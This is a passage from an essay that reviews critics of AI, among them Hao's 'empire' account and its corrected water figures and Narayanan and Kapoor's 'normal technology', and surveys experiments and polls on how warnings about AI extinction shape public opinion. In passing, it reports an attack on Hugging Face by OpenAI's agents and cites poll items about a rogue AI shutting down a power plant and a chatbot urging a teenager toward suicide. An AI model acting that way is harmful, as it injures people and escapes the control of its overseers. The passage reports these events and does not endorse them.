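### AI as an empire

Hao was the first journalist to profile OpenAI, and her book was a finalist for a National Book Critics Circle award, according to Democracy Now!. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that she sees AI as a colonial project that extracts labour, energy, minerals, land and water. She finds several parallels with the old empires. AI companies take writing and art that belong to others, pay poor people very little to do unpleasant work, and employ so many leading researchers that they influence what the public knows about AI. They also claim a civilising mission, in which a good empire has to grow strong enough to defeat an evil one.

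Hao's strongest evidence is about labour. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could teach its models to avoid such material. In this view, the people most at risk are these workers and the communities near mines and data centres. The remedies are decent pay, openness about training data and energy use, and a right for communities to refuse. Hao also wants smaller systems built for a particular purpose, such as the speech recognition a Māori broadcaster made to help preserve its language.

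Hao grants that AI companies do not use the violence of real empires. They also need permission to build, which the colonial powers seldom asked for. The comparison with empires is still useful because it draws attention to ownership, and it applies even if AI is highly capable. If a few companies own the best models and the data centres that run them, every improvement gives those companies more power over the people who rely on them.

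### The water figures in *Empire of AI*

The book's best-known error concerns a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, calculated that this implied each resident used 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink to survive. He suspected that somebody had mistaken cubic metres for litres. Hao (2025) checked and confirmed that a Chilean government document had used the wrong unit. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the true ratio was 1.045 rather than 1,045.

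The corrected figure still depends on how much water the data centre is assumed to use. Hao uses 169 litres a second, the most that Google would have been allowed to take. Masley expected the centre to use about a fifth of that, as a Google site in Oregon with the same limit does. He also compared the centre's use with that of the whole municipal water system, which serves about 650,000 people, and concluded that demand would rise by about 3 per cent. At the permitted maximum, it would rise by nearly 10 per cent. Hao kept the maximum because scientists have not agreed on how far to reduce it when estimating actual use, and because companies can ask for more water later. In Spain, for example, Amazon asked to use 48 per cent more water at three existing data centres.

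Hao's second correction was to a global forecast. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that figure for withdrawals, the water that data centres and their power stations take from rivers and other sources. Power stations return most of this water, and the study projected that only about a tenth as much would evaporate and so count as consumption. Hao changed the word to "use", and Masley praised her for making both corrections.

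The corrections weaken her picture of AI as a heavy user of the world's water, but they do less to weaken her account of Cerrillos. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centres, most of which were not running AI, accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. Undark (2025), republishing a *WIRED* article by Molly Taft, points out that a request to supply one building with more water than a whole district's residents use is still serious in a country that has had almost 15 years of drought. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told Taft that water is not a nationwide crisis in the United States but will be a big problem where it is already scarce.

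The error helped the industry, which was already arguing that data centres use less water than America's golf courses. The correction may not have changed many minds, though. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* predicted that the belief would outlast it. Taft suggests that people who never worry about the water used to make a burger object to a chatbot's water use because they doubt that AI is worth it, and a better estimate doesn't address that doubt.

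### AI as a billionaires' ideology

Becker, the astrophysicist who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares, connects superintelligence with two other Silicon Valley hopes, living forever and settling space. In his view, all three promise that growth never has to stop and that technology will solve every human problem, which suits people who are already rich. His strongest arguments are about physics, and they have held up better than his doubts about thinking machines. He points out that Mars has no breathable air, its soil is toxic and radiation reaches its surface, so Earth would be a better place to live even after the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs.

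Duran used to work in politics and now writes a newsletter about the political ambitions of Peter Thiel and other technology investors. His book, *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*, entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number three in August 2026 (Duran (2026), in *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Bestseller!*), higher than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached. Duran sees the danger as very rich men using their money and companies to escape democratic control.

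This frame supports wealth taxes, limits on political spending and competition law, which would make as much sense if AI stopped improving. Its weakness is that it groups people more by their circle than by their aims. Becker places Yudkowsky in the same world of ideas as the billionaires, but Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down their most valuable projects, and Thiel has called him a servant of the Antichrist. Legislators also can't use an owner's beliefs about the future to judge whether a company's product is safe.

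### From snake oil to "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their subject more than the other critics. Their book was about products already on sale. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is about the coming decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society at the pace people change their habits and organisations. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

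"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and the economy slowly reorganises around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained very little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A laboratory can therefore release a much better model every few months while hospitals and courts change far more slowly.

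They therefore favor resilience, or preparing society to withstand accidents and attacks, over drastic measures meant to stop a superintelligence. They argue that such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, because its main harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. The British magazine Prospect contrasted their essay with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* had appeared the same month.

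The essay's conclusion doesn't follow from slow adoption alone. AI may spread slowly at first and then much faster, because it can help design its own successors, which electricity never could. Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, but he still denies that any laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work.

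Most recently, in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and placed it on a chart of responses to AI. The chart's two axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow that change. Many chief executives take only the power seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put their hopes in slowing AI's development. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously. If AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

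They now call AI transformative, but this is less of a reversal than it sounds because they had said the same of electricity. Their recommendations have changed more. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, and it dismissed the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. In 2026 they call for "dramatic institutional change" and plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself. They have also moved away from some of their natural allies. They give bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress, whereas Bender and Hanna admire unions that keep chatbots out of the workplace.

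They have some evidence that obstacles remain. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, because a computer could check it. But these are the first results of a test they plan to repeat, and the agents may soon do better.

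Resilience is good protection against criminals, accidents and faulty products. A hospital that can work without its computers will survive an attack on them, whoever is behind it. It is less clear that resilience would help against a superintelligence that could plan around every defence, which is the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Kapoor and colleagues still include alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals, as one part of their approach.

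A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, thought "normal technology" could become a catchphrase and expected people to misread it. The reviewer stressed that the essay does not argue against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Narayanan has since moved closer to the critics who write about labour. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much research aims to replace workers and too little to help them.

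### Contracts, court orders and data-centre votes

Narayanan and Kapoor have the clearest link to official policy, though through a research paper rather than their book. In July 2024 a branch of the US Commerce Department published a report on AI models that anyone can download. It judged them by their "marginal risk", meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with other tools, and cited a paper on the idea by Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others. The report advised against restricting such models for the time being. The World Bank's website also has slides for Narayanan's talk on their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The slides include a section on what policymakers should do, but they are not evidence that the Bank followed his advice.

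*AI Snake Oil* came out in the United States on 24 September 2024. The next day, the Federal Trade Commission announced cases against five companies over deceptive uses of AI, including one that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Such cases take months to prepare, so the regulator had evidently noticed the problem independently of the book.

Much the same is true of the labour remedies in *The AI Con*. The contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023, two years before the book appeared, stops studios from forcing them to use AI or treating a chatbot's draft as a reason to pay them less. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, but that October California's governor vetoed a union-backed bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

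Hanna told Hendrix in May 2025 that educating the public was going well but educating policymakers had been "really awful". They spoke on the day the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban less than six weeks later, but books had little to do with its decision.

The campaigns against data centres have achieved the most. In Chile, a court told Google to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer under Cerrillos, and Google halted the project in 2024. A local group, MOSACAT, had found the water figure by reading all 347 pages of Google's application. Hao's *Empire of AI* came out after the residents had won and recorded their victory. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups warned Congress that data centres threatened the country's water and climate. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender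 and Hanna's podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, celebrates American voters for rejecting data centres in November 2026. The hosts have an obvious interest in reading the results that way, and people also vote against data centres because of noise, electricity bills and the loss of farmland.

Critics of hype and company power can point to contracts, enforcement cases and a cancelled building, all of which have binding effects, although most of these came before the books and owe little to them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn of extinction, have a congressman who quotes their book's title and consulted one of them, but his bill has not passed. The type of danger explains part of the difference. Training a superintelligence requires no permit from a town council, but building a data centre does, so its neighbours have a document to read, an official to lobby and a decision to challenge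 in court.

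## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Researchers can test whether an argument changes people's minds by asking them the same questions before and after they hear it, or by randomly assigning people to hear different arguments. Several have done this with warnings about AI, though mostly using headlines, short articles and talks rather than whole books.

### The Harvard book talk

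The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably the survey of the audience at Soares's Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the book's case for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Before and after the event, they asked people how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if AI companies went largely unhindered. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

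About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but it could only move in large steps because there were so few ranges to choose from.

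People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person, who had heard nothing before, also raised their estimate. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to follow the objections, such as that a model trained on human writing may understand human values. But only two experts changed their answer, and the rest may have heard the arguments before.

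The audience also became more confident, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The added confidence doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate, because an hour with a persuasive speaker can make someone overconfident.

A split of 29 to 6 would be very unlikely if people had been equally likely to move up or down, so something changed the answers. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the effect. Soares also had an interest in the outcome as a co-author of both the book and the paper, though the paper discloses most of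 its other weaknesses.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed with the 2023 statement that Altman and Amodei signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024. The great improvement in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend a talk with this title are also likely to be worried already. The survey ended that night, so it can't show whether the change lasted, and it tested a talk and a discussion rather than the book.

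### A packet of alarming articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* comes closer to testing how reading affects opinion. In its "Doomsday" group, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe.

The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. The factor for safety testing was about 37. The packet did not noticeably change whom people blamed for harm or whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the main claim of most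 extinction warnings.

The finding about safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change may come from the questions. A comparison with the 718 other people in the study, who read neutral articles, could have settled this, but the published analysis compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

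The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. The researchers gave people two versions of the same articles, with and without such language, and found little or no difference in their views. This suggests that an article's claims matter more than its wording, at least after one reading. Years of exposure to such language could still have an effect.

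### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this argument and said, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made much the same argument in *Scientific American* that year.

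The objection is plausible because frightening stories are easy to repeat. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities says that the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest danger.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, is the best test so far. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*,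 so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance. If the critics were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In every group, people thought that AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

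One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of just one. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence, which shows no consistent distraction.

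The experiments also made it fairly easy for people to worry about every danger at once. People rated each danger separately, and reading five headlines takes much less time than following a subject for years. Governments have to choose, because a committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. A foundation can also spend its money only once. Extinction warnings could therefore push present harms off the agenda even if voters cared about those harms as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the effects on institutions, funding and regulation remain an open question. Answering it would require counting hearings, grants and staff, which a survey can't do.

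### Extinction, jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three dealt with extinction, and the others covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and the extinction messages came last.

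They blame the poor result partly on psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger they have never experienced. They suggest that the title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" may catch people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss the message. This is a guess, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experiments on how these habits of mind affect people's responses to warnings about AI.

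Because people had to choose between the messages, the one that ranked last may still persuade them. The study had no control group to show whether any message changed anyone's behaviour. According to its summary, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most popular theme may not lead to much political action. The paper was written by people at campaigning organisations, who have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

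Dial tests produced more encouraging results for those who warn of catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script, which cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

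The two rounds used different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore explain only part of the difference between the rounds. Still, the result suggests that conservatives discount warnings from AI executives, which is awkward for politicians who quote them as their main evidence.

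In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without saying who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that those who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed.

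This does not show that the pope is more persuasive than Hawley, because few people would object to asking engineers to be moral, whereas Hawley's statement accuses an industry of serving a rich elite. Respondents also didn't know whose words they were reading, so the survey can't show whether a pope's name makes people more or less likely to agree. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, although some respondents complained that the questions favoured the AI industry.

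The same survey asked when an AI company should face major fines. Seventy per cent wanted fines if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, however, messages about children did much better than messages about extinction. People may take a large-scale danger as seriously as harm to a child if they can picture the danger, which would also explain the reaction to the Hugging Face story. Nobody has tested this directly by describing the same catastrophe in abstract terms to some people and in concrete detail to others.

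### Metaphors and thoughts of God

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI instead of supplying them, and collected almost 12,000 between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10 per cent of the metaphors compared AI to a tool and another 10 per cent to a brain. Only 1 per cent compared it to a god and 0.5 per cent to a thief. Over the period, people became more likely to describe AI as a teacher or a friend and less likely to call it a computer.

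People who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. This correlation doesn't show that calling AI a god makes people trust it, since someone who already trusts a chatbot may describe it as all-knowing. Religious comparisons were rare among ordinary Americans, at least when researchers asked for a metaphor without mentioning religion.

A well-known set of experiments seemed to find a more surprising link between religion and trust in AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's advice on subjects from food to mutual funds and dental treatment. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so human advisers lose their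 advantage. Their evidence came from eight experiments with 2,462 participants and data from 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers.

A later replication did not find the effect. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments and judged the evidence "less compelling" than the original paper had claimed. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, classes the attempt as failed and lists correlations of 0.03 or less, where zero would mean no effect.

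*Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024), by the original researchers, proposes that the effect of thinking about God on trust in AI depends on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. That is possible, and nobody has repeated the other three experiments. The international data can't establish the claim on their own, because religious and less religious countries differ in many other ways. For now there is no good reason to believe that thinking about God makes people trust AI.

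### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans are worried about AI by almost every measure. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. That November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a 32-country Ipsos survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

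Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the question. Our World in Data cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent said it was. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

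These figures are compatible because people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect their house to burn down. The Hugging Face attack happened between the two polls and may have increased concern, but the change of question probably matters more. Nearly three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, but almost nobody treats AI as a priority, so campaigners and their opponents can both cite accurate figures.

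In *The Argument*'s poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and also ranked AI that high, so most of the voters who ranked AI in their top two were probably worried about something else, such as their jobs.

Polls find much more concern about a danger when they ask about it alone than when they make people choose between dangers. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the sentence about extinction that Kestin and Soares later used at Harvard. It is easy to agree that something should be a global priority without having to say what should rank below it. The same problem affects the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns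 for AI regulation, and an off switch sounds like a sensible requirement for any machine.

People who fear AI tend to support regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were more likely to oppose it. But the people in the first round of the Engagious groups supported safety tests, incident reports and kill switches whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

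A book may therefore achieve little by persuading more people that AI needs rules, since most already think so. It could achieve more by persuading them to care enough to vote on the issue. Toscano and Stone found some sign that this is possible. They described a hypothetical candidate for Congress, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random, and asked people whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates of both parties gained support by backing laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children. However, people's answers about hypothetical candidates are a poor guide to how they vote, and Toscano and Stone did not ask about extinction.

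### What officials think

Politicians' views on AI can change quickly without a book prompting them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be bad rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

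ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes. The 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction signed by AI scientists and executives also came out before the second survey finished. The officials worried mostly about other things, with 83 per cent expecting more surveillance and 69 per cent more misinformation.

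More than half of the local officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. This gives writers and lobbyists an equally good chance to influence them, because a politician who knows little about a subject may rely on the first clear account they hear. However, 57 per cent of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress may be harder to influence, because they have more staff and hear from more lobbyists.

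### Why a rise after publication proves little

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Any increase in public concern over the following year could also have come from the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic or the film *The AI Doc*, and concern may have been rising before the book was published.

In the internet search data that Trippenbach and colleagues examined, searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, a month before the book appeared. The rise seems to have been a by-product of news reports about a 16-year-old's death rather than a result of the publisher's advance publicity. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more at the same time, after those reports appeared.

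National polls are also poorly suited to studying a book's readers. If 300,000 Americans read a book about AI, that is roughly one adult in 900, so a poll of 1,000 people would include about one reader. Even if the book persuaded every reader, the poll could not detect it. A book can change national opinion only through reviews, interviews and politicians who repeat its argument, and pollsters can't separate their effects from those of other news.

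### How to measure a book's effect

A better study would randomly assign people to read the book or not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this method with short passages, randomly assigning AI experts to read a text by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article about AI that does not mention extinction. The *WIRED* group provides a baseline, because reading anything about AI might affect people's answers.

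To test the effect of a whole book, researchers could recruit several thousand adults who are willing to read one and divide them into three groups. One group would receive *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another a book about AI that does not predict extinction, and the last a book on an unrelated subject. Beforehand, a month later and six months later, everyone would rate the dangers of AI and rank it against other issues. The researchers could also offer everyone a chance to write to their representative and count how many do, since writing takes more effort than agreeing with a survey statement.

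Many people would not finish their book. The researchers would still have to include them in the results, because those who finish a book about extinction are probably the ones who find it convincing. Including them makes the measured effect smaller and the study more expensive. Statisticians express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. If the book moved opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and everyone read it, each group would need 400 people. If only half read it and the others did not change their minds, the average effect would fall to 0.1 and each group would need 1,600.

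Researchers could study the effect on legislation in a similar way. A publisher could send the book to a random half of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, and researchers could then compare the two groups' speeches and bills. Legislators in the same state talk to one another, so the book's arguments would spread to people who had not received it, which would hide part of the effect. Choosing whole states at random would reduce this problem but leave only 50 units to compare. The advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't provide such evidence, because MIRI and its allies chose who received them.
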